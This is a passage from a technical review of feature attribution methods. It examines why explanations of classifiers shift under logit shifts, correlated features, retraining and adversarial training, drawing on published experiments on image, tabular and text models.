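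*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a standard image network. After a deliberate alteration of this kind, heatmaps computed from the logits tended to highlight the upper left corner regardless of the image's class, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities didn't change. In principle, this can also happen without tampering. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs and the same probability gradients around an image but very different logit gradients.

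One remedy is to explain a quantity that the shift can't affect, such as the probability. However, the gradient of the probability becomes tiny when the network is confident. With two classes, it equals the gradient of the difference between the logits multiplied by $p(1-p)$, a factor of about 0.001 at 99.9% confidence. Another option is to explain the logit minus the average of all the logits. This difference is $x_1/2$ in both versions of the example.

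### Two ways to train a classification layer

The freedom to shift logits may explain a large effect that Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) report in *How to Probe*. They froze pre-trained image networks and trained only a new classification layer, called a probe, on top of each. The pre-training methods included DINO, MoCo v2 and BYOL, which learn from unlabelled images, and CLIP, which learns from images with captions. They trained each probe with either cross-entropy, the usual loss for softmax probabilities, or binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision.

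To compare the explanations, they placed images of different classes in a grid and explained one class at a time. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell, so in a two-by-two grid an evenly spread heatmap would score 25%. The results for ImageNet include both ordinary ResNet-50 networks, explained with layer-wise relevance propagation, and B-cos networks, whose design allows a direct breakdown of each class score into contributions from pixels:

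| Pre-training | Ordinary, cross-entropy | Ordinary, binary | B-cos, cross-entropy | B-cos, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% | 43% | 80% |
| MoCo v2 | 50% | 80% | 48% | 81% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% | 43% | 71% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% | | |

Changing the loss for one layer raised the score by 18 to 40 percentage points. Gairola and colleagues conclude that how the classification layer is trained matters much more than the pre-training method. The B-cos results support this well, since scores for a given loss differ by at most 10 points between pre-training methods. The ordinary networks support it less well, because even with the better loss their scores range from 51% to 92% across pre-training methods, a spread as large as any difference the loss produced.

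Gairola and colleagues hypothesise that the cause is the shift in the logits. Adding one fixed vector to the weights of every class shifts every logit equally but leaves the probabilities and the cross-entropy loss unchanged. They illustrate this with two equivalent probes whose explanations scored 65.7% and 11.9%. Binary cross-entropy does penalise such a shift, because raising every logit also raises the predicted probabilities of the wrong classes.

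The gradients of the two losses make this hypothesis more specific. For an image with internal features $a$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights of class $c$ is $(p_c - t_c)\,a$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ and $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both $p_c$ and $t_c$ sum to 1 over the classes, so the gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the class weights at its random starting value, unless weight decay shrinks it. With binary cross-entropy, the separate probabilities needn't sum to 1, so the training data can change the average, for instance by lowering every class's weight on a feature that most classes share.

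But the example of two equivalent probes shows only that a shift in the weights *can* cause a difference this large. The cross-entropy and binary probes aren't equivalent to each other, so they may also rely on different features. A direct test would give a cross-entropy probe the same average weights as its binary counterpart, which wouldn't change any probability, and measure how much of the gain appears. One reason to doubt that the shift explains the gain is that Grad-CAM showed no consistent improvement for ordinary networks, even though a shift directly changes its heatmap when it explains the logit of a linear layer. The gradient multiplied by the input didn't consistently improve for these networks either, which Gairola and colleagues attribute to their noisy gradients.

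### Two copies of one feature

Two models can also agree on all the available data because the data contain the same information twice. Suppose a table lists each applicant's income in euros and again in dollars. After standardisation the two columns are identical, so $x_1 = x_2$ in every row, and the model

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

depends only on the sum $w_1 + w_2$. If the best total weight is 1, then $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(3, -2)$ all give the same predictions but different input gradients.

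Without a penalty on the weights, the random starting point determines which solution training reaches. Gradient descent gives both weights the same update at every step, so the difference between them never changes. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. If another seed starts them at −0.1 and 0.3, they end at 0.3 and 0.7, which reverses the ranking of the two features.

A penalty can remove some of this freedom. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights and lasso the sum of absolute weights:

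| Weights | Ridge: $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | Lasso: $\lvert w_1\rvert + \lvert w_2\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (3, −2) | 13 | 5 |

Ridge has a single best solution, the even split. Lasso rules out the solution with opposite signs, but the other three are equally good, so the result depends on the algorithm. Coordinate descent starting from zero gives all the weight to whichever column it updates first, so swapping the two columns in the spreadsheet would swap the explanation.

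Real features are more often strongly correlated than identical, so their coefficients can vary less, but still considerably. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) analyses all the ridge models whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest. For two standardised features with correlation $\rho$ and a negligible penalty, each coefficient can differ from its lowest-loss value by up to $\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\rho^2)}$ in either direction. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is 0.1 for uncorrelated features and 0.32 at a correlation of 0.95. A coefficient of 0.3 could therefore be slightly negative in another model that fits almost as well. The feature's Shapley value would also change sign, so a feature that counted against an applicant would count in their favour.

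### Why no single ranking fits every good model

*The Attribution Impossibility*, the source of an earlier comparison between Kernel SHAP's noise and retraining, turns this kind of reversal into a theorem. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance, and it uses three terms in its own sense. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attribution for $j$ is larger. It is stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it orders every pair of features. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of Integrated Gradients.)

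The theorem states that if two good models order some pair of features oppositely, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose one model gives income a larger attribution than savings and another does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for the second model as well, but a ranking faithful to that model must put savings first, which is a contradiction. If the ranking instead puts savings first, the same argument gives a contradiction with the first model.

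The proof is sound, and *The Attribution Impossibility* includes a version checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. The conclusion follows almost directly from the premise that good models rank the features in different orders, which the paper derives from symmetry. If two correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them in a good model gives an equally good model with the attributions swapped, so a training method that treats the two features alike should produce each order half the time.

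Some collinear pairs keep a stable ranking across models, so the paper's abstract is too strong in describing the ranking of any such pair as a coin flip. In the paper's own experiments, 50 boosted-tree models were trained on the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data, where the features are measurements of cell nuclei. The worst perimeter and the worst area, which had a correlation of 0.98, swapped places 48% of the time. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped only 2% of the time, because one feature was clearly more important. On data from the lender Lending Club, none of three correlated pairs was unstable. Lasso often keeps exactly one feature from a correlated group. The paper treats this as always true, but a weak lasso penalty will keep both features if an outcome depends equally on them and their correlation is 0.5.

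Under the theorem, an explanation method can still have any two of the properties. A bank that ranks features separately for each model keeps faithfulness and completeness. If it instead averages over many models and reports ties, it gives up completeness.

### How common are unstable rankings?

*The Attribution Impossibility* surveys 77 public datasets to find out how often this matters. For each one, it trains 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds and ranks the features by their average absolute SHAP value. A dataset counts as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 reverses order in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

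A dataset counts as unstable if even one pair of features has an unstable order, so the result depends heavily on the number of features. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. A swap between the 40th and 41st most important features counts as much as a swap at the top, though few people would see it. The survey therefore supports the claim that most of these datasets have some arbitrary ordering, but it does not show that 68% of published top-three lists would change.

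The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because a sample of 20 models may miss some unstable pairs. But a sample that size can also wrongly flag stable pairs as unstable. A pair whose true reversal rate is 5% will exceed the 10% threshold about 7.5% of the time, and a dataset with dozens of correlated pairs gives many opportunities for this error.

Another problem is that each seed in the detailed Breast Cancer experiments changed the train-test split as well as the model's own randomness. When only the training seed changed and the data stayed fixed, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435. The paper attributes the difference to the changing test sets, but the training data had varied too, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. The survey seems to avoid the effect of changing test sets, since it describes computing SHAP values on a fixed sample of 500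 cases from each dataset.

### Refits of credit and insurance models

Black and colleagues measured how often ordinary retraining changes the explanation of an individual case. For each of their tabular datasets, they trained 500 neural networks that differed only in their initial weights and compared the input gradients of 24 of them, which gives 276 pairs. They also compared different cases within one network, to see how similar two explanations are when they have only the model in common. The figures are top-five agreement:

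| Dataset | Same case, two networks | Two cases, same network |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Seizure (brain recordings) | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Adult Income | 0.83 | 0.46 |

On German Credit, two networks' explanations of the same applicant shared an average of 1.35 of their top five features, compared with 1.0 for one network's explanations of two different applicants. Although the networks trained on the Seizure data were about 97.5% accurate, an explanation from one was slightly less informative about another network's explanation of the same recording than about the same network's explanation of a different recording.

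German Credit is an extreme case for several reasons. Black and colleagues had only 700 training examples, and at least one pair of networks gave different labels for 57% of test applicants, compared with 9% on Adult Income. They had also split the 20 original attributes into 61 columns, one for each category. The explanations for two networks that both rely on an applicant's checking account may therefore highlight different columns for it and count as disagreeing. Even so, removing one training example, rather than changing the initial weights, was enough to reduce top-five agreement to 0.49.

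Brunet and colleagues took more care to isolate the model's effect on explanations. They computed Shapley values with the same background cases and samples for every model, so two identical models would always have identical explanations. This excludes the variation between reruns that was so large for Kernel SHAP on the Give Me Some Credit data.

They built two groups of models for each of three datasets. One group contained 100 models that shared the best configuration and differed only in their seed. The other contained the top 36 of 1,224 models from a search over logistic regression and two types of neural network. The results below are averages over 1,000 people and all pairs of models within a group:

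| | UCI Credit Card | Give Me Some Credit | Safe Driver (insurance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different top three, new seed | 51% | 36% | 43% |
| Different top three, best of search | 79% | 60% | 77% |
| Contradiction in top five, new seed | 9% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Contradiction in top five, best of search | 55% | 29% | 24% |

A top three counts as different if even one feature or sign has changed. A contradiction is more serious, because it means a feature among the five main reasons raises a person's risk in one model and lowers it in the other. Contradictions were fairly rare when only the seed changed but common among the best models from the search. Those models had also trained on different random portions of the data, so the higher rate isn't due to the choice of model and hyperparameters alone.

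Brunet and colleagues found that checking whether models disagree about a prediction is a poor way to detect unstable explanations. Disagreement in predictions had almost no correlation with disagreement in explanations on two of the datasets, and a weak to moderate correlation on Give Me Some Credit. Models can agree that an applicant is risky while their scores slope in different directions around that applicant, as in the income and savings example.

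### Medical images

Medical imaging provides similar but more limited evidence. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) independently trained two networks of the same design, InceptionV3, to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The two networks' heatmaps differed considerably for all five explainers they tried. When they compared InceptionV3 with a network of another design, Grad-CAM gave the most similar maps and the two SmoothGrad methods gave the least similar. This may be partly because Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to show small differences in position. With only two networks of the same design, it is hard to know how typical their differences are.

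*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* covers more models, which diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the retina. It compares networks of the same design trained on five different selections of the data. The median correlation between heatmaps was generally between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and higher for ResNet50 and Xception. Part of the disagreement may come from the different training images, and part from random variation in areas of the picture that affect neither network's diagnosis.

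*Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports that the overlap between chest X-ray networks' heatmaps and regions marked by experts varied substantially over five runs that differed only in the networks' initial weights. Accuracy also varied substantially, so this is weaker evidence that equally accurate models can give different explanations.

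### Text classifiers

A film review that calls the acting "superb" and the script "brilliant" contains two words that each indicate a positive review. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, suggest this redundancy as one reason why explanations highlight different words when a text classifier is retrained. They trained pairs of classifiers on four datasets, using four pre-trained language models such as BERT. Both classifiers in a pair started from the same language model and differed only in the random initial weights of the layers added on top.

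For texts that both classifiers labelled the same way, Zafar and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to compare the top 25% of words in the two explanations. The average similarity was 0.68 for the input gradient, 0.67 for SmoothGrad, 0.65 for Kernel SHAP and 0.56 for Integrated Gradients. A similarity of 0.56 means that the two lists share about 72% of their words, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The results for Integrated Gradients ranged from 0.35 to 0.82 depending on the dataset and language model.

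Some of this agreement between gradients seems to reflect the shared language model rather than a shared way of judging reviews. When Zafar and colleagues replaced the added layers with random ones, the input gradient's top words still had an average similarity of 0.69 to the originals, as high as between two trained classifiers. For Kernel SHAP, the similarity fell to 0.29. Some similarity is unsurprising, because the classifier with random layers kept the rest of the trained network.

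If interchangeable words are the problem, scoring larger units should help, because "superb" and "brilliant" may then fall into the same unit. *More Than Words* (2021) tested this by scoring whole sentences. Sentence scores agreed better than word scores between differently initialised classifiers in 8 of 12 cases. Agreement also depends on the explanation method. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared ten BERT models that differed only in their random initial weights. Its method, ALTI, which tracks how information from different words mixes inside the network, gave more similar attributions across the ten models than gradient methods did. ALTI may capture what the models have in common, or it may be less sensitive to real differences between them.

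Fine-tuning a pre-trained model with a new seed doesn't always change its explanations much. *The Attribution Impossibility* fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 2,000 film-review sentences with five seeds and ranked words by the attention they received in each model. The rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.96, and 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs were unstable. Adding random noise to the attention weights instead made 88% of the pairs unstable, but the noise was much larger than the changes from fine-tuning, and the paper doesn't report whether the noisy models were equally accurate. The fine-tuning result is more relevant to someone who retrains a classifier.

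Bogaert and colleagues, whose French news classifiers highlighted different words after retraining, also trained a logistic regression on the same task, using hand-designed linguistic features. It was slightly less accurate, but training always reached the same solution, so the explanation for a given article never changed. As with ridge regression and the two income columns, this repeatable explanation is still not the only reasonable one, since a different penalty could divide the credit between similar features differently.

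## Why robust training makes gradients steadier

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify slightly altered images correctly. Its objective contains no term for attributions, yet the robust model's input gradients usually change less when the image changes slightly. A short calculus argument explains why, but it applies only to changes in the input of a single trained model, so it doesn't imply that training a robust model twice will produce similar gradients.

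### From the worst-case loss to a small gradient

Let $g = \nabla_x L$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small change $\delta$, the loss is approximately $L(x) + g\cdot\delta$. The largest value that $g\cdot\delta$ can take when $\delta$ has size at most $\epsilon$ is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of $g$, so

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_*$$

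The dual norm depends on the norm used to bound $\delta$. If $\delta$ can have a Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon$, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of $g$. If each pixel can change by at most $\epsilon$, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values in $g$. For $g = (3,-4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the worst Euclidean change is $(0.06,-0.08)$, which raises the loss by 0.5, and the worst per-pixel change is $(0.1,-0.1)$, which raises it by 0.7.

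To first order, adversarial training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient. With the per-pixel bound, this penalty is a sum of absolute values, as in the lasso, so it should concentrate the gradient on fewer pixels. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports this pattern using the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with $\epsilon = 0.1$ raised the index for input gradients from 0.49 to 0.68. On Imagenette, where $\epsilon$ was only 1/255, the index rose from 0.51 to 0.53.

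### Why a small gradient is not enough

Whether the gradient stays the same as the input moves depends on curvature. Suppose the gradient of a function $f$ changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ (here a limit on curvature, not the softplus setting with the same symbol):

$$\lVert\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\rVert \;\le\; \beta\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

Software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, so the change matters mainly in relation to the length of the gradient:

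$$\frac{\lVert\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\rVert}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert} \;\le\; \frac{\beta\,\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert}$$

For an input change of length 0.1, three invented models have these limits:

| Gradient length | $\beta$ | Largest change | Largest relative change | Largest rotation of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 5 | 0.5 | 30° |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30° |
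| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6° |

The second model's gradient and curvature are both ten times smaller than the first model's, but its heatmap is no steadier. The third model's heatmap is steadier because its curvature is 50 times smaller than the first model's, while its gradient is only ten times smaller. Robust training therefore guarantees a steadier gradient direction only if it reduces curvature by a larger factor than it reduces the gradient.

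Even a relative change of 0.1 can reorder features with similar scores. In the invented loan application, the two runs differed by about that much, and the applicant's two main reasons changed completely.

### Why adversarial training also lowers curvature

A network could reduce the first-order penalty by having a tiny gradient at each training image and a steep one right beside it. That would defeat an attack that takes one step from the image, but projected gradient descent recomputes the gradient at each step and would find the steep part. With a second-order approximation, the worst-case loss is at most

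$$L(x) + \epsilon\lVert g\rVert + \tfrac12\epsilon^2\nu$$

for the Euclidean bound, where $\nu$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Curvature thus adds to the loss that adversarial training minimises.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, calculate how much closer curvature can bring the nearest adversarial example. If the loss has to rise by $c$ before the label flips, and the loss is quadratic near $x$, the smallest successful change $r$ satisfies

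$$\lVert r\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g\rVert^2}}-1\right)$$

With a gradient length of 1 and $c=1$, the limit is 1 on a flat surface, 0.5 when $\nu = 4$, and 0.2 when $\nu = 40$. All three cases have the same gradient at $x$.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the effect of adversarial training by fine-tuning ordinary ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. They then estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues at 100 test images and found that they had fallen sharply on both datasets. A ReLU network's logits are linear within small regions and change slope abruptly between them, so their exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The experiment therefore compared gradients at points a short but finite distance apart, which is also the relevant comparison for whether a heatmap changes between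 two similar images.

The attacks on the CIFAR-10 network give indirect evidence of the same change. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy was 38% under a one-step attack and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. Afterwards, it was 61% and 57%. The extra steps now hardly helped the attacker, as one would expect if the gradient at the original image still points toward higher loss across most of the permitted region.

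Lower curvature could still be a side effect of robustness, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained networks to have low curvature without adversarial examples. They trained directly for a stable loss gradient by penalizing its squared change over a short step, divided by the step's squared length. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way classified 36% of images correctly under a strong attack, compared with 44% after adversarial training and 0% after ordinary training. Stable gradients therefore seem to account for much, but not all, of the robustness that adversarial training produces.

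### Does curvature fall by more than the gradient?

In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) measured the ratio that matters for a heatmap's direction, the size of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, and averaged it over the test images. The figures below are for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, all about 77% accurate on unaltered images. The last column shows accuracy under an attack of length 0.1.

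| Training | Gradient length | Size of Hessian | Relative curvature | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 38% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 61% |
| Low-curvature design | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 40% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 65% |

Adversarial training made the gradient 2.5 times shorter and the Hessian 12 times smaller, so relative curvature fell, as the calculation requires, by a factor of about four.

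The low-curvature design combines a modified softplus with limits on how much each layer can amplify its input. It achieved almost the same relative curvature as adversarial training, but compared with the ordinary network, its gradients were slightly larger and it was barely more robust. A model can therefore have comparatively steady gradients without resisting attacks, because robust predictions also need small gradients.

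These measurements use the gradient of the loss, whereas most heatmaps use the gradient of a logit. Srinivas and colleagues chose the loss because all the logits can shift together without changing any probability. Such a shift also leaves the loss on adversarial examples unchanged, so adversarial training can't prevent it from making the logit gradients unstable.

Part of the fourfold drop may also come from changes in the gradient's length rather than its direction. In a linear classifier with two classes and weights $w$, the loss gradient is $-(1-p)w$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. Its direction is constant, but its length changes with $p$, which gives a relative curvature of $p\lVert w\rVert$. A classifier with smaller weights will usually have lower relative curvature, even though the direction of its heatmap is no steadier. Measuring the angle between gradients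 at neighbouring images would avoid this problem.

The guarantee is useful only for small input changes. To a quadratic approximation, the relative change in the gradient is at most the relative curvature times the length of the input change. For a length of 0.001, this bound is 0.27 for the ordinary network and 0.06 for the robust one. For a length of 0.1, the bounds are 27 and 6, which are too large to be informative. However, these bounds apply to the worst direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that only a few curvature eigenvalues were large, so a random input change of the same length will usually change the gradient much less.

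*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* argues that a high learning rate lowers curvature, much as adversarial training does. Large steps can't settle in a sharp minimum, so they tend to leave the network in a region where small changes to the weights have little effect. The first layer connects these weight changes to changes in the input. It computes $Wx$, and replacing $x$ with $x+\delta$ has the same effect on that product as adding $W\delta x^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ to the weights. A network that tolerates small changes to $W$ should therefore tolerate small changes to $x$. The formal result needs further assumptions, including that training is close to convergence. Using a high learning rate adds almost no training time, while an explicit curvature penalty makes training take about four times as long.

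### SmoothGrad needs fewer samples on a flatter model

Lower curvature should also make SmoothGrad less dependent on one of its own settings, the number of samples $N$. Let $M$ be the gradient at a noisy copy $x+u$ of the image, where $u$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ pixels. The sampling variance of the averaged heatmap, added up over all pixels, is

$$\frac1N\,\mathbb E\lVert M-\mathbb E M\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac1N\,\mathbb E\lVert M-\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\beta^2\,\mathbb E\lVert u\rVert^2}{N} \;=\; \frac{\beta^2\sigma^2 d}{N}$$

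The first step holds because the mean of the gradients has the smallest average squared distance to them of any fixed vector. The second step uses the limit on curvature.

Halving $\beta$ halves the upper limit on the typical error, so the flatter model needs a quarter as many samples for the same guarantee. If error is measured relative to the gradient's length, the number of samples needed is proportional to the square of relative curvature. If the fourfold drop in relative curvature on CIFAR-100 carried over, a robust model with about 45 samples would have the same limit as an ordinary model with 800. The choice between 50 and 800 samples would then matter much less for the robust model.

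Without information about curvature, the guarantees are far weaker. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) uses only the fact that its gradient scores lie between 0 and 1. For a standard ImageNet image, 50 samples guarantee with 95% probability that every score is within 0.395 of the value it approaches as samples increase, a margin too wide to be useful on that scale. Reducing the margin to 0.031 takes 8,192 samples.

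SmoothGrad's noise also changes the image much more than adversarial training does. At a noise level of 0.15, the noise for a 224-by-224 colour image has a length of about 58, nearly 20 times the bound of $\epsilon = 3$ used to train Bansal and colleagues' robust GoogLeNet. But this noise is spread over 150,528 directions and moves the image by only about 0.15 along any one of them. If the gradient changes mainly along 100 directions, the noise moves the image by about 1.5 within them, which is half of $\epsilon$. It is plausible that the gradient changes mainly along a few directions, because few eigenvalues are large. The argument may well extend to SmoothGrad, but the formula alone doesn't prove it.

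### LIME, occlusion and SHAP

Occlusion changes an image greatly in a few meaningful directions, such as one that hides a dog's ear. A 29×29-pixel patch covers 2,523 colour values. If it changes each by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance between the altered image and the original is about 15, five times the training bound of 3. When LIME hides half of the image, the same calculation gives about 82. Adversarial training provides no guarantee about the model's output at either distance, and neither explainer uses the gradient, so a flat loss surface around the original image doesn't ensure steady scores.

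A 5-pixel patch changes the image by only 2.6, which is within the bound, so training discourages any change in the output. The occlusion scores will therefore tend to be small, and small scores don't necessarily have a stable ranking.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive a guarantee that does cover large alterations. Suppose an explainer removes the same features from $x$ and $x+\delta$ and fills the gaps with the same baseline values. The two altered inputs are then at most $\lVert\delta\rVert$ apart. If the model's output never changes faster than $\Lambda$ per unit of distance (its Lipschitz constant), the two outputs differ by at most $\Lambda\lVert\delta\rVert$. Each occlusion or SHAP score is a difference between two such outputs, or an average of such differences, so it changes by at most twice that amount. Over all $d$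 features,

$$\lVert a(x+\delta)-a(x)\rVert \;\le\; 2\sqrt d\,\Lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

where $a$ is the vector of scores. Curvature doesn't appear, so the model may bend sharply as long as its output never changes too fast. The limit on that rate has to hold everywhere, though, including for half-hidden images, whereas adversarial training limits it only near the training data. The guarantee is also loose, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. With 20 features, $\Lambda = 1$ and $\lVert\delta\rVert = 0.1$, the limit is 0.89, nearly the full range of a probability.

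The guarantee weakens further if SHAP fills in missing features with values that are likely given the known ones. A small change in income may then alter the likely values of savings, which adds a second source of change to the scores.

Filling gaps with fitting values also has an advantage when the *model* changes. Lin and colleagues prove that two models' scores differ by at most $2\sqrt d$ times the largest difference between their outputs, which is measured only on realistic data for fitting values but over all possible inputs for unrelated ones. They tested this on two logistic regressions with coefficients $(5,0,3,1)$ and $(0,5,3,1)$, using data where the first two features were identical, like an income listed in both euros and dollars. The two models' SHAP scores were nearly the same with fitting values but could differ greatly with the other methods.

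Lin and colleagues' main experiments on real data used weight decay, which tends to lower the Lipschitz constant by keeping the weights small. They trained networks on 4,898 white wines described by 11 features, with weight decay between 0 and 0.01, then added random noise to the test cases and computed exact Shapley values from all 2,048 feature subsets. The Shapley values changed less as weight decay increased, whichever way they filled in the removed features. Occlusion, SHAP and another removal method showed similar trends on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, although strong weight decay could reduce accuracy on Imagenette. On the wine data and MNIST, the pattern also appeared in rank correlations, which don't depend on the size of the scores, so smaller scores can't be the whole explanation. They only speculate that other ways of lowering the Lipschitz constant would work too, and these experiments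 didn't include adversarial training.

Attention weights, which some people use as attributions for transformers, are another exception. They sum to 1 in each row, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* shows that they are less stable when they can become more concentrated. Weights that can move from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ can change by a Euclidean distance of 1.41, compared with only 0.14 for weights confined to between $(0.55,0.45)$ and $(0.45,0.55)$. A higher learning rate allows more concentrated attention, so it can make attention weights less stable even though it steadies gradients.

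### How curvature allows manipulated heatmaps

An attacker can exploit high curvature to choose the heatmap. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the change was hardly visible, and obtained the heatmap of a cat photograph. They searched for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert a(x')-a_{\text{target}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert^2$$

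The first term moves the heatmap towards the target, and the second keeps the network's output the same. In tests on VGG-16 with 100 images for each of six explainers, the predicted class never changed and the heatmaps closely resembled their targets.

Dombrowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation. All the images that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface is flat, the gradient keeps its direction wherever an attacker moves the image along it. The gradient can turn sharply over a short distance only if the surface bends sharply. They prove that the gradient's direction changes by at most the surface's greatest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along the surface. On a crumpled surface, that distance can be much longer than the straight line between the two images, so two nearly identical photographs can have very different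 heatmaps.

As a defence, they replaced ReLU with softplus when computing the heatmap, without retraining the network. This recovered the original heatmaps and made new manipulations harder. For a network with one layer, using softplus is equivalent to SmoothGrad with unlimited samples and a particular noise distribution, but it needs one gradient calculation instead of dozens. However, the smoothed heatmap describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

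This account suggests that robust models' attributions should be harder to manipulate, since their loss surfaces are flatter. Levine and colleagues nevertheless observed that standard adversarial training didn't produce attributions that resist attack. The prediction and the observation are compatible because lower curvature limits how far the gradient can turn, but an attacker who wants to change the top-ranked pixels can target those with nearly equal scores, which a small turn is enough to reorder.

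### Why robust gradients resemble the object

The gradient heatmaps of robust image models often show the outline of the object, while those of ordinary models look like static. Low curvature alone can't explain this, because a linear classifier has no curvature and its weights can still look like static.

One explanation is that robustness forces the gradient to point in the same direction as the image. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from a linear classifier that predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. The distance from an image to the decision boundary is

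$$\frac{\lvert w\cdot x\rvert}{\lVert w\rVert} = \lVert x\rVert\,\lvert\cos\theta\rvert$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient $w$. For $x = (3,4)$, the distance is 3 if $w$ points along the first axis and 5, the maximum, if $w$ points along $x$. In this model, being further from the boundary and having a gradient more like the image are the same thing. A linear model has the same gradient for every image, though, so it can't resemble each one separately. Only a nonlinear network can do that, and for such networks the equality is generally no longer exact.

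Etmann and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST and ImageNet, using networks trained with various penalties on the loss gradient instead of adversarial training. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, although it levelled off on MNIST. Within a single MNIST network, the images furthest from the boundary also had the best-aligned gradients, but no such relationship was visible within an ImageNet network. For ImageNet, the theory therefore predicts how the typical heatmap changes between models but not which images will have clear heatmaps.

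Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, focus instead on the decision boundary, and "normal" means perpendicular to it. A vector perpendicular to the nearest part of the boundary shows which pixels would change the label most efficiently. In an ordinary ReLU network, the gradient at an image may be perpendicular only to the extension of some other piece of the boundary. But if the gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, it differs from the gradient at the nearest boundary point by at most $\beta$ times the distance to that point. Images are usually further from the boundary in robust models, so this limit tightens only if $\beta$ falls by a larger factor than the distance grows.

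For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average difference between the two gradients fell from 8.48 in an ordinary network to 0.41 in one trained with $\epsilon = 3$. The drop on CIFAR-10 was similar. Wang and colleagues didn't divide these differences by the length of the gradients, which adversarial training also shortens, so the improvement in direction may be much smaller than twentyfold. Comparing images within the ordinary ImageNet network gives better evidence. When an image's two gradients were closer, its heatmap tended to overlap more with the box people had drawn around the object (correlation 0.40), but two of the four measures of localisation showed little or no such relationship. The theory covers only gradient methods, so it doesn't apply to Meaningful Perturbation or Grad-CAM.

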